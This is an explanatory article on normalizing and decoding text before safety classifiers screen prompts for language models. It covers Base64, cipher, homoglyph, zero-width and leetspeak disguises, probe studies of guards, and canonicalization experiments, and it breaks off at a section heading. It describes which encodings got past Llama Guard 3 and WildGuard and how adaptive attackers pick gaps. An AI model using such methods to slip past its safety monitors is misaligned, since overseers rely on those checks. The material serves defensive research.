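# Decoding and normalizing inputs and outputs before safety classification

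## Why a small classifier can miss what a larger model understands

Decoding and normalizing turn unusual text into ordinary text before a safety classifier examines it. The classifier, commonly called a guard, protects a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, by labelling each prompt or response safe or unsafe. The model it protects, which answers the user, is called the target model. Companies use guards because a model's own training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. But guards are usually much smaller than the target, so they may be unable to interpret a request in a cipher, in odd characters, in a rare language or inside a picture, even when the target can interpret it easily.

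### From prompt to answer

A typical system runs an input guard, a target model and an output guard in sequence. If the input guard labels the user's prompt unsafe, the system returns a fixed refusal and the target never receives the prompt. Otherwise the target writes its answer, and the output guard checks it either before the user gets it or piece by piece while the target is still writing. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls guards the front-line defence for hosted models that take images as well as text, partly because an operator can add one without changing the target.

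Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used to run separate classifiers on prompts and answers. It later replaced them with one that reads the answer together with its prompt, because the separate classifiers could miss code words. For example, an answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent unless the classifier can also see the prompt, where the user made the phrase stand for chemical reagents.

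### Why operators keep guards small

A guard runs on every message, though nearly all messages come from people with harmless intentions. To catch a few attacks, it adds to the operator's costs and delays every message.

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and WildGuard has 7 billion. Anyone can download these two guards, and researchers often test them. Meta also offers a far smaller guard, Llama Prompt Guard 2, with either 86 million or 22 million parameters. It expects developers with limited hardware and English-only text to prefer the 22-million version, although that version stops slightly fewer attacks.

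Guards are kept this small partly to limit delay. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a commercial guard that must answer nine in ten calls within 100 milliseconds. To meet this limit, the guard produces a single word fragment, allow or block, and the system rejects any prompt longer than about 4,000 fragments (2.1% of real traffic) without examining it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. The hardware differs, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a guard of that size clearly leaves little room under a 100-millisecond limit for anything slower. Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict classify better, but Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, judge them impractical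 for services with heavy traffic because of the delay and the extra text they generate.

Cost is the other reason, and it may matter more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a small input guard can run at the same time as the target, so the user need not wait longer for the first word. But using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet still adds about 25% to the cost of running the system. The other guards in their comparison needed roughly 9%, 2% and 0.6% of the target's computation, which gives operators a reason to consider the ones that need the least.

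A compromise is to screen every message with a small guard and pass only the suspicious ones to a better guard. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a system at Anthropic. The first guard was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. But as the earlier Cunningham paper points out, if an attacker can disguise a prompt so that the first guard confidently classifies it as harmless, the second guard never receives it. Anthropic's final version partly avoids this problem by replacing the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the target model's internal activity, so the screening draws on the target's own processing of the text. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of guards.

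### The mismatch, and where the idea came from

The classic account of the mismatch concerns a single model. A language model is pretrained on an enormous range of text, then learns to refuse harmful requests from a much narrower set of examples. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that the model therefore has skills that safety training doesn't cover, a failure they called mismatched generalization.

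Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 plain characters, which software uses for things like e-mail attachments. They tested 32 harmful prompts taken from, or modelled on, the safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 in ordinary text, and to 11 in the most effective of several Base64 versions. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer either way. It did not understand the Base64 requests, and about 29 of its 32 replies to them were too confused to count as an answer or a refusal.

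The weaker model was safer on that test because it could not decode Base64. If it were used as a guard for GPT-4, the same inability would make it miss encoded requests that GPT-4 can read. Wei and colleagues also concluded that a filter cannot flag a harmful request written in Base64 if it cannot decode it. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

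The models in that study are long out of date, so its percentages are not a guide to current ones. Its argument about filters is less dated, because operators still have the reasons given above for using small guards. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) credit DecipherGuard, a 2025 system, with demonstrating the failure on guards specifically. They add that a guard may recover the meaning of an encoded request and still label it safe, a possibility the 2023 account leaves out.

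A harmless sentence shows how differently the forms behave.

| Form | The sentence | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | The library opens at nine. | People, guard and target |
| Base64 | `VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZS4=` | Any program with a Base64 decoder; GPT-4 could follow it in 2023 and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not; hardly any person unaided |
| Look-alike characters | Thе librаry оpеns аt ninе. | People, who notice nothing; a word filter finds almost no word it knows; language models vary |
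| Another language (Welsh) | Mae'r llyfrgell yn agor am naw. | Welsh speakers and large multilingual models; a guard trained on a few languages may not |

In the look-alike version, the letters a, e and o are Cyrillic. They look the same on screen as the Latin letters but have different codes, and such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. As for Welsh, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the official description of the larger of Meta's two small guards, lists eight languages, far fewer than a large target model's pretraining data contains.

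All three rewritten versions are encodings in a broad sense, because the target can recover their meaning. *Blind, Not Weak* uses the term "decode gap" for the drop in a guard's block rate when requests it would block in plaintext are encoded.

### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to undo the disguise. Canonicalization maps the many ways of writing a text to one standard form, so that Cyrillic "а" becomes Latin "a", and decoding reverses a code such as Base64. Either way, the guard receives plain English about a library. Fixed rules for this are predictable and need little compute, but they cover only the forms someone has written a rule for. A language model can decode many more. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues have the target itself transcribe any text in an image and then restate the request in plain words, under instructions not to answer it, so the model doing the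 decoding is as capable as the target. This adds one or two calls to the larger model before the guard starts, which reduces the savings from using a small guard.

Translation into English, or whichever language the guard handles best, works for the Welsh sentence. It is less suited to Base64, unless the translator recognizes the encoding and decodes it.

An operator can also restrict formats. A bank's customer-service assistant might accept only the alphabets its customers use and write only ordinary prose, without code blocks or ciphers. This removes the formats that could hide harmful content, but it also blocks their legitimate uses, which may be very few for a bank but would be most of what a programming assistant offers.

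Finally, the system can use a detector that estimates whether a prompt looks like normal language, and block the prompt if it doesn't, without anyone knowing what it means. This can stop a cipher that nobody has written a rule for, but it can also block a person who pastes in a garbled error log and asks what went wrong.

The alternative to all four is to train a guard large enough to read such text without help. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives an idea of how much computation this can take. In some launches, a larger reasoning guard used up to 16% of the total, although in areas such as biology small, fast classifiers first selected what it should review.

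### Canonicalize before you validate

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check an input before converting it to standard form, when they should convert it first.

A program that should only hand out files from the folder "/safe_dir/" might check that the requested path begins with those characters, and then work out which location the path refers to. If an attacker asks for "/safe_dir/../", the check passes because the beginning is correct. But two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program resolves the path to "/", the top of the whole file system. The check was sound, but the program applied it to the requested path instead of the resolved location. MITRE's corrected version works out the location first, checks the result, and passes on that same result.

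*pyscg-0044*, a rule for Python programmers from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has an example closer to the look-alike letters. A program scans text for a dot and a slash, the usual sign of an attempt to reach files outside a folder. The attacker instead uses a wide slash from East Asian typography and a different Unicode character that resembles a dot. NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure, would convert both to the ordinary characters, but the program runs it only after the scan, to write a tidy log entry, so the scan finds nothing.

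Cleaning an input can also make it dangerous. OpenSSF gives the example of a broken HTML tag that becomes a working script tag once a program removes one stray character. For a related reason, MITRE warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second decoding can produce something that no check has covered.

The rule of checking last also applies to guards, but much of the difficulty arises because a language model reinterprets its input after the guard has checked it. In the corrected program, nothing reinterprets the location once it is settled. Decoding Base64 is part of how the target answers, so there is always one more decoding step after the guard. Checking last therefore works only if the earlier steps have undone every disguise that the target can undo. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that no filter much faster than its target can catch every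 harmful prompt.

### Which text the target should receive

MITRE's corrected program passes on exactly what it checked, but in the *Blind, Not Weak* system, the target answers the original prompt if the guard labels the plain restatement safe.

There are decent reasons to give the target model the original input rather than a normalized version. If a user asks why a Base64 string won't decode, the model needs the string. If a user asks which letters in a suspicious web address are Cyrillic, the answer is useless if the system has already replaced them. A restatement by a language model loses more than a few characters. Zhang and colleagues placed requests inside images and counted how many of the original content words survived each step. The transcript kept 79.6%, and the decoded restatement kept 39.6%. Those were short harmful requests, so the percentages need not hold for ordinary use,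 but the restatement was limited to one or two sentences, which is too short to replace a document such as a contract.

If the target is given the original request and the guard is given a restatement, the two may receive different requests. If the restatement drops or softens the harmful half, the guard approves the restatement and the target answers the harmful original. This problem arose with computer code in the same paper, where turning a code-wrapped request into prose removed signs that the guards relied on.

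Passing on the normalized text closes this gap, since the target then receives only text the guard has also seen, but users lose whatever the conversion removes. Whether this is better than passing on the original seems to depend mostly on how much is lost. Folding a wide slash into a normal one harms almost nobody outside typography and programming, so the target may as well get the normalized version. A paraphrase or translation can lose much more. Passing on the normalized text also doesn't guarantee safety, because any cipher the conversion misses will still reach the target.

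A middle course, called re-screening, runs the guard on the text both before and after decoding and blocks the prompt if either version looks unsafe. The guard can then catch warning signs that decoding removed, but the extra check can also misjudge harmless prompts. In *Blind, Not Weak*, re-screening increased refusals of harmless requests for all ten pairs of guard and target.

### How to count successes and failures

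Three common measures in this field are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The guard stops 90 of the harmful requests in plaintext, but only 40 after the tester encodes them.

The block rate, the share of prompts of a given kind that the guard stops, fell from 90% to 40%, so the decode gap is 50 points. Sixty encoded requests reach the target, which refuses 25, misunderstands 15 and gives a harmful answer to 20. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer from the whole system, is 20%. The guard also blocks 6 harmless requests and the target declines another 3, so over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or refuses, is 9%.

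Someone who looked only at the guard might have reported that 60% of the attacks succeeded. Some studies count this way, including Zhang and colleagues' *Unread or Unenforced?*, which treats attack success as one minus the block rate. That is reasonable for a study of guards alone, but it doesn't measure what a target would have answered.

A block rate also means little unless we know how often the guard blocks harmless requests. A guard that blocked everything in Base64 would score 100% on Base64 attacks but be useless for harmless Base64 requests. Guards differ a lot in how many harmless requests they block, even without encoding. When the same team ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmless prompts that matched the topics of harmful ones, one guard blocked 22 more than the other.

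Finally, averaging success rates across disguises can understate the risk. Suppose a second disguise also gets 20 harmful answers, and only 5 of them come from requests that the first disguise had already broken. The average success rate is still 20%, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and picks the disguise that works best for each request, gets 35 of the 100. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven disguises in *Blind, Not Weak* and found that the average understated such an attacker's success rate roughly fourfold.

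## Do guards fail to read encoded text, or read it and let it through?

Decoding a prompt before the guard classifies it makes sense if the guard can't work out the prompt's meaning by itself. But a guard might understand the prompt and still label it safe, in which case decoding would address the wrong problem. The block rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, because the harmful prompt gets through either way.

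In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues try to distinguish two reasons a guard lets encoded text through. In a capability failure, the harmful content never appears in the guard's internal activity. In a policy failure, the content is there but the guard labels the prompt safe. Training a guard on more examples of correct verdicts could well fix a policy failure, but it can't do much about a capability failure because the guard has no content on which to base a better verdict.

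*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already provided evidence that a model can represent harm without acting on it. The researchers gave open chat models harmless instructions, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether the instruction could cause harm, to which the correct answer is no. When they pushed a model's internal activity in the direction typical of harmful requests, it tended to answer yes. When they pushed it in the direction typical of refusals, it usually still answered no. Harmfulness and refusal therefore seem to be partly separate inside these models.

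*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found something similar in guards. It compared pairs of records of an AI agent using software tools. The messages and final action in each pair were identical, but one record left out information about the tool the agent called, which made the action unsafe. The guards' verdict scores identified the unsafe record no better than chance, while a simple reading of their internal activity identified it up to 94% of the time. Neither study used encoded text, so they don't show how often policy failures explain the decode gap.

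### How a probe works

A language model turns each word fragment of a prompt into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer after layer. A linear probe is a formula that tries to predict something from one of these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the model's numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, those numbers contain some information correlated with harmfulness.

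Zhang and colleagues applied this to Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench and 100 harmless requests on matching topics. They trained the probe on these prompts in plaintext, then ran it on the same prompts in 19 encodings without retraining it. Twelve of these were ciphers and codes, such as Base64 and Morse code. Two changed the order of words or letters, and five replaced characters or added marks and invisible characters. A short line before each encoded request named the encoding.

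Not retraining the probe is important because a probe trained on encoded prompts could succeed by finding any difference between the harmful and harmless sets, even if the guard had decoded nothing. A probe trained on plaintext should work on encoded text only if the encoded request produces a similar pattern inside the guard.

The team measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They counted a harmful prompt as decoded if it scored above 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding.

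They took the guard's verdict from the same run by comparing the scores it gave to its "safe" and "unsafe" labels. This needs no second model as a judge, but it is easy to read the scores at the wrong position. One guard produces two line breaks before its verdict, and reading its scores too early made it appear to block nothing when it actually blocks almost everything.

Combining the probe's reading with the verdict gives four possible results for a harmful prompt.

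| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard passes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe finds harmful content** | Blocked on content: the guard works as intended | Decoded but not blocked: a policy failure |
| **Probe finds none** | Blocked without decoding: the guard may be reacting to the look of the text | Never decoded: a capability failure |

If the probe is unreliable for an encoding, the team calls that encoding unmeasured. Its prompts don't go in the "never decoded" cell, because nobody has shown that the guard can't decode them.

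### Why most of the early results were false

Most of the probe's apparent successes disappeared when Zhang and colleagues added four controls. The usual check is to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and test whether the real result beats the shuffled ones. By that check alone, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard, which would have meant that both guards understood most of the ciphers and still let nearly all the harmful requests through. But a probe's performance may reveal more about the probe than about the model, a warning Belinkov (2021) had already relayed in *Probing Classifiers*.

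One problem was that the harmful prompts were longer, averaging 86 characters against 74 for the harmless ones, and the encodings preserve this difference. Predicting harm from length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. When the team shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, the probe passed on just 6 encodings for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard.

Some of those passes still made little sense, because the guard almost certainly couldn't decode the text. A guard only gives verdicts, so the team asked the general-purpose model underlying each guard to write out the hidden message instead. Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind Llama Guard 3, decoded nothing in 12 of the 19 encodings, and the Mistral model behind WildGuard decoded nothing in 14. If the guards are no better at this than their parent models, the probe's scores on those encodings must come from something other than decoded content.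 The team set a floor at the average of these scores plus two standard deviations, and discarded any encoding whose score did not exceed it. This method adapts the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which a probe can solve only by memorizing.

The floor removed the study's most dramatic result. On one Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, Llama Guard had seemed to decode 77 of the 100 harmful requests and then let them through. It blocked none, and its parent model could not decode the cipher at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that a false positive with this method looks like a high decoding rate with no blocking, which would also be the most publishable finding.

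Memorization was harder to detect. The probe had been trained on plaintext versions of the same requests, so it might have matched an encoded request to one labeled harmful in training. To prevent this, the team trained the probe on half of the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. Memorization can raise a score only if the encoded request is still recognizable inside the guard. It therefore inflated the scores on lightly altered text but had almost no effect on the undecodable ciphers that set the floor, so the floor could not have revealed the problem.

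The remaining control tests whether guards block a prompt just because of the line naming its encoding, which came with every encoded prompt. The team put the same line in front of plaintext requests. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plaintext requests with the line for combining marks, which are accents and similar signs attached to letters. It blocked only 25 of the 100 harmful requests that actually contained such marks. Because WildGuard raised so many false alarms on harmless text, its 56 apparent policy failures on that encoding were not believable.

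| Control, added to those above it | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling test | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling only among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from encodings the parent model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Testing only on requests the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |
| Plaintext with the same wrapper | 3 | 3 |

The same three encodings remain for both guards: look-alike letters, invisible zero-width characters inserted into the text, and reversed word order. Reversed word order leaves every word readable, so the team uses it only as a comparison. The team can therefore separate policy failures from capability failures for only two encodings that disguise the words, neither of which is a cipher.

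### What the guards blocked and what they passed

| Form of the 100 harmful requests | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by WildGuard | Decoded but not blocked (Llama Guard 3 / WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 98 | 99 | not applicable |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 | 3 / 4 |
| Zero-width characters | 83 | 71 | 8 / 7 |
| Reversed word order | 65 | 73 | 5 / 3 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 | unmeasured |
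| Twelve ciphers and codes | 0 to 2 | 0 | unmeasured |

Both guards failed on the ciphers. Llama Guard blocked 2 of the 100 requests in ROT13, a simple letter substitution, and neither guard blocked any request in the other eleven ciphers. The study doesn't prove that the guards could not read these requests, though that is the obvious explanation. A linear probe reads one position in one layer, so it could miss content that the guard stores in a more complicated way.

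Other evidence makes it more likely that guards fail to read encoded text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on five character ciphers. The AUROC was only about 0.60. They then fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers and attached the same probe without retraining it. The AUROC rose to as much as 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plaintext. If the original model could already decode the ciphers, it's hard to see why teaching it to do so would have helped so much. However, they tested Llama Guard's parent model, not Llama Guard, and only one of the five ciphers is also in Zhang and colleagues' list.

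Zero-width characters are the only case in which the study reports a policy failure that remains after every control, at 8 requests per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. The counts were 17 and 23 before the team excluded requests the probe had already seen. The counts for look-alike letters were smaller, and were as low as zero across the random splits.

Zhang and colleagues treat those small numbers as lower bounds, because a probe that can't rely on memory tends to miss some decoded prompts. But the threshold also creates false positives. A prompt counts as decoded if it scores above 75% of the harmless ones, so a quarter of harmless prompts would count too. WildGuard passed 29 harmful requests with zero-width characters. If the probe scored those 29 no differently from harmless text, about 7 would still count as decoded, which matches the study's count. For Llama Guard, which passed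 17, the same calculation gives about 4, while the study found 8. The evidence for policy failures is therefore weak for WildGuard and only somewhat better for Llama Guard.

The overall AUROC of 0.77 on this encoding is better evidence that both guards represent much of the harmful content. It can't show that they represented it in the particular requests they let through, or that the part of the guard that produces the verdict could have used it. The team proposes to test this by removing the probe's direction from the guard's activity and checking whether the verdict changes. Even that might not settle the matter. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model depends on the information. The model may carry the same information in other directions.

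The guards also rarely blocked text merely because it looked encoded. For the three surviving encodings, at most 1 request per 100 was counted as "blocked without decoding". This count comes from a lenient threshold and a probe that had seen the requests before, so it probably overstates how well the guards can read encoded text. The block rates are stronger evidence, because a guard that blocked strange formats would surely block Morse code or a long string of binary digits, and both guards passed every such request.

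The study covers only two guards and one set of English prompts. Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in full-width letters (wide versions of the Latin alphabet used in East Asian typography), while WildGuard blocked none. An operator therefore can't assume that a result for one guard applies to another.

### Which repair suits which failure

Text that a guard can't read needs either a decoder or a guard that can read it. The clearest case is a request inside an image, which a text-only guard never receives. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues found that text-only guards blocked none of these requests until the target model transcribed the image. The block rate then rose to between 67% and 90%. Diagnosing this failure doesn't require a probe. For ciphers, a program can sometimes decode the text before the guard runs.

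A probe on the target model could read encoded text better, and Anthropic used one for its first screening step. The results from He and colleagues suggest that such a probe could work on a new cipher without retraining, as long as the target understands the cipher well enough, but they did not test it against attackers who optimize against the probe. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also raises some doubt about how much probes add. It makes its comparison at equal false-alarm rates, which is what an operator would care about.

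For text that the guard reads but passes, training is the natural remedy. Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe to give the verdict in place of the model's written answer. On six sets of agent records, the probe scored 80.7 on a 100-point measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms, while the best existing guard scored 62.3. On sets the probe had not trained on, its lead shrank to 62.6 against 61.1, though more elaborate versions scored up to 65.7. Reading content that is already inside a model can help, but much of the gain may depend on training with similar examples.

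Training on encoded prompts can also teach a guard to block disguised text whether or not it is harmful. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 940 harmful prompts covering ten kinds of disguise, including ciphers and role-play templates. Its block rate on disguised prompts rose from about 58% to 92%. All 940 training prompts were labeled "unsafe", so the guard may have learned either to understand the disguises or to block anything that resembled them. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions with no encoding. Zhang and colleagues' test does include harmless encoded prompts.

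Retraining a guard to handle zero-width characters may not be worthwhile, since a program can delete them before the guard runs. An operator that wants to refuse ciphers and other odd formats altogether will have to add a separate rule, because neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard does this by default.

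## Cleaning up Unicode characters

A program can delete zero-width characters with one line of code, but these are only one of several ways to disguise text. Full-width letters, Cyrillic look-alikes and digits in place of letters each need a separate operation. These disguises exist because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, covers the world's writing systems and so contains many characters that look alike or differ only in style.

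Cleaning up Unicode characters takes almost no time and can greatly raise the block rate. WildGuard blocked 99% of harmful requests in plain text but none in full-width letters. A standard conversion restores the plain letters exactly, so it should bring the block rate back to 99%.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose someone disguises the sentence about the library. They write "The" in full-width letters, replace the "a" in "library" with a Cyrillic one, split "opens" with a zero-width space (shown here as ¦), and write "nine" as "n 1 n e".

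| Step | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Ｔｈｅ librаry op¦ens at n 1 n e. |
| NFKC normalization | The librаry op¦ens at n 1 n e. |
| Delete invisible characters | The librаry opens at n 1 n e. |
| Replace look-alikes | The library opens at n 1 n e. |
| Repair spacing | The library opens at n1ne. |
| Reverse digits used as letters | The library opens at nine. |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines NFKC, the procedure in OpenSSF's wide-slash example, using two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers one character stored in two ways, such as "Ç" as a single character or as a C followed by a cedilla. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants of style, such as full-width letters, superscripts, circled digits and the single character "¼" for 1/4. NFKC breaks characters down under both kinds, puts any accents in a fixed order,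 and then recombines letters and accents where Unicode has a single character for the pair. A milder form, NFC, uses only canonical equivalence, so it would leave the full-width "The" unchanged.

NFKC leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a". It also keeps the zero-width space, which has no plainer equivalent, so a program has to use a list to find and delete invisible characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, deletes everything in Unicode's "format" category, including zero-width characters and the marks that control writing direction.

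To handle look-alikes, the program needs a table that pairs each one with the letter it imitates. The best-known table is part of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2025), which helps software detect deceptive names, such as "paypal" with Cyrillic a's. Roughly, the program splits accented characters into letters and accents, deletes invisible characters, replaces every character with a standard look-alike, and splits accented characters again. The result is called a skeleton. If two names have the same skeleton, a person could confuse them.

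A skeleton is for comparison only. The Consortium likens it to a hash code, a short value that programs use to compare data, and says it is not for display. In one of its examples, the digit 1 becomes the letter l. This is harmless when both names are converted the same way, but it would turn "n 1 n e" into "n l n e", leaving no digit for the last step to reverse. The table above therefore assumes a shorter list of only letters from other alphabets.

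The last two steps are guesses. Nothing in the text proves that "n 1 n e" was a single word, and a rule that joins single letters would also join a student's quiz answers, "a b d", into "abd". Collapsing repeated letters is also a guess, since "coool" could be "cool" or "col". Replacing letters with digits is known as leetspeak, and programs reverse it with a fixed table. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for finding abuse in gaming chat, turns 1 into i, 3 into e, 4 into a, 5 into s and 7 into t. People also use 1 for l, so this table would turn "1ibrary" into "iibrary". The open-source library translit leaves digits alone because reversing them would damage model names such as "gpt-4o", version numbers and quantities.

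### The order of the steps

Applying the same steps in a different order can give different results. Old books use a long s, "ſ", which looks like an f without its full crossbar. As paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* points out, NFKC turns it into s, but the Unicode look-alike table turns it into f. "ſaid" therefore becomes "said" if NFKC runs first and "faid" if the table does. Another paultendo post, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts 31 such conflicts among roughly 6,565 entries. Running NFKC first, as translit does, avoids them, and so does using a short table without the disputed characters.

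*DeBERTa-ConPara* describes its pipeline as idempotent, meaning that a second pass changes nothing. This is useful for an operator to test, because it means the same input can safely be processed twice.

Cleaning a classifier's training data is a separate decision from cleaning its inputs. An earlier version of the detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* cleaned both its training texts and the texts it had to classify. The final version cleans only the texts it has to classify, because cleaning the training texts removed the disguised examples the detector could learn from. The same may be true of guards, but this would need testing.

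### A Polish guard with and without cleaning

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tests a cleaning step on a Polish safety classifier of the same name. With 124 million parameters, the classifier is far smaller than Llama Guard 3. It gives each text five yes-or-no labels, for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its canonicalizer replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, rejoins spaced letters, collapses repeated letters and reverses leetspeak, but leaves web addresses, e-mail addresses and numbers unchanged.

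The team disguised 520 harmful Polish prompts in six ways and ran the guard on them with and without the canonicalizer. They measured macro F1, which scores each of the five labels on missed cases and false alarms and averages the scores equally. The guard scored 0.496 out of 1 on the undisguised prompts. They also measured flips, the share of labels that differed from the guard's own labels for the undisguised prompts.

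| Disguise | Macro F1, not cleaned | Macro F1, cleaned | Flips, not cleaned | Flips, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
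| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, cleaning recovered about three quarters of the lost score and removed two thirds of the flips. It worked perfectly on look-alike letters, presumably because the canonicalizer had an entry for every look-alike the team used. The guesses worked less well, but still much better than no cleaning.

The combined disguise remained a problem, perhaps because guessing becomes harder when disguises overlap. In "n 1 n e", for example, the 1 stands alone, so a rule that protects numbers could leave it in place. The team chose not to restore missing accents, which would also require guessing. Polish "sąd" means a court and "sad" an orchard, so a program would need context to tell which one the writer of "sad" meant. The guard still performed fairly well without the accents.

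The flip rate is probably more informative here than the macro score. Nearly all the prompts count as crime and very few as vulgar, but the macro score gives both labels the same weight, so a handful of vulgar prompts can move it a lot. A flip doesn't always mean that a harmful prompt got through, though. If the guard's vulgarity label changes but it still labels the prompt as crime, an operator that blocks on any label would still block it.

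Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the disguises and the rules that reverse them, and three of the six disguises had also appeared in the guard's training. The results therefore show that cleaning works on disguises its designers can anticipate. An adaptive attacker would look for a character the rules don't cover.

The test also used only harmful prompts, so it can't measure how often cleaning makes a harmless message look harmful. More false alarms would be a problem for Baszta, which already flagged 35.7% of the harmless texts in a separate Polish test set without any disguise.

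### How many look-alikes to replace

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tests of detectors for AI-written text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on English documents, with each set to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents. Earlier studies had mostly disguised only the machine-written documents, but Shill and Nandi also disguised the human ones to measure how many the detectors would wrongly flag.

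Inserting zero-width characters made one detector flag 98% of human-written documents. Deleting the characters brought this back to 1%, and the full cleaning procedure restored 97% of the altered documents byte for byte. Every detector returned to its normal performance.

Look-alike letters were harder to clean up because the result depended on the replacement table. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 pairs, nearly all Cyrillic and Greek, with the 1,861 UTS #39 entries that map to ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation). They tested both on two document collections, RAID and DetectRL, which contain different look-alike attacks.

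| Collection | Table | Substitutions reversed | Untouched documents altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | Full list | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full list | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The short table covers the characters that RAID's attack uses, so RAID is an easy test for it. On RAID, the full list reversed hardly any more substitutions and altered over five times as many untouched documents. On DetectRL, the short table missed more than a third of the substitutions, while the full list missed 2% and altered few untouched documents. The full list therefore seems much more useful against an unfamiliar attack than against a known one.

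Even on RAID, the short table missed a character. The attack replaces capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, and the table lists only the Greek one. Largely for this reason, the table restored only 31% of the documents exactly, although it restored almost every letter. An unrestored capital I hardly affects a detector that scores a whole document, but gaps in the table could matter more to a guard if an attacker learned which characters it lacked and used only those.

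Reversing more substitutions did not make the detectors more accurate. After cleaning with the full list, they caught 80% to 105% as many disguised machine-written documents as undisguised ones, compared with 86% to 104% for the short table. Cleaning with the full list also made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more unaltered human documents, while the short table did this to none. Shill and Nandi attribute these results to the full list converting many different characters to the same letter. For instance, it converts a look-alike of capital I to a lowercase l, which leaves the word misspelt.

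These figures may not apply to guards. Many of the detectors measure how predictable each word is, so a misspelling can directly change their scores. A guard checks text for harmful meaning, so a wrong letter may affect it less. For a guard, missing a harmful request may also be worse than misspelling a harmless one, which would favour the longer list.

Character-mapping tables don't help when an attacker changes the words themselves. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, and Unicode cleaning left the documents practically unchanged.

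### What cleaning does to ordinary text

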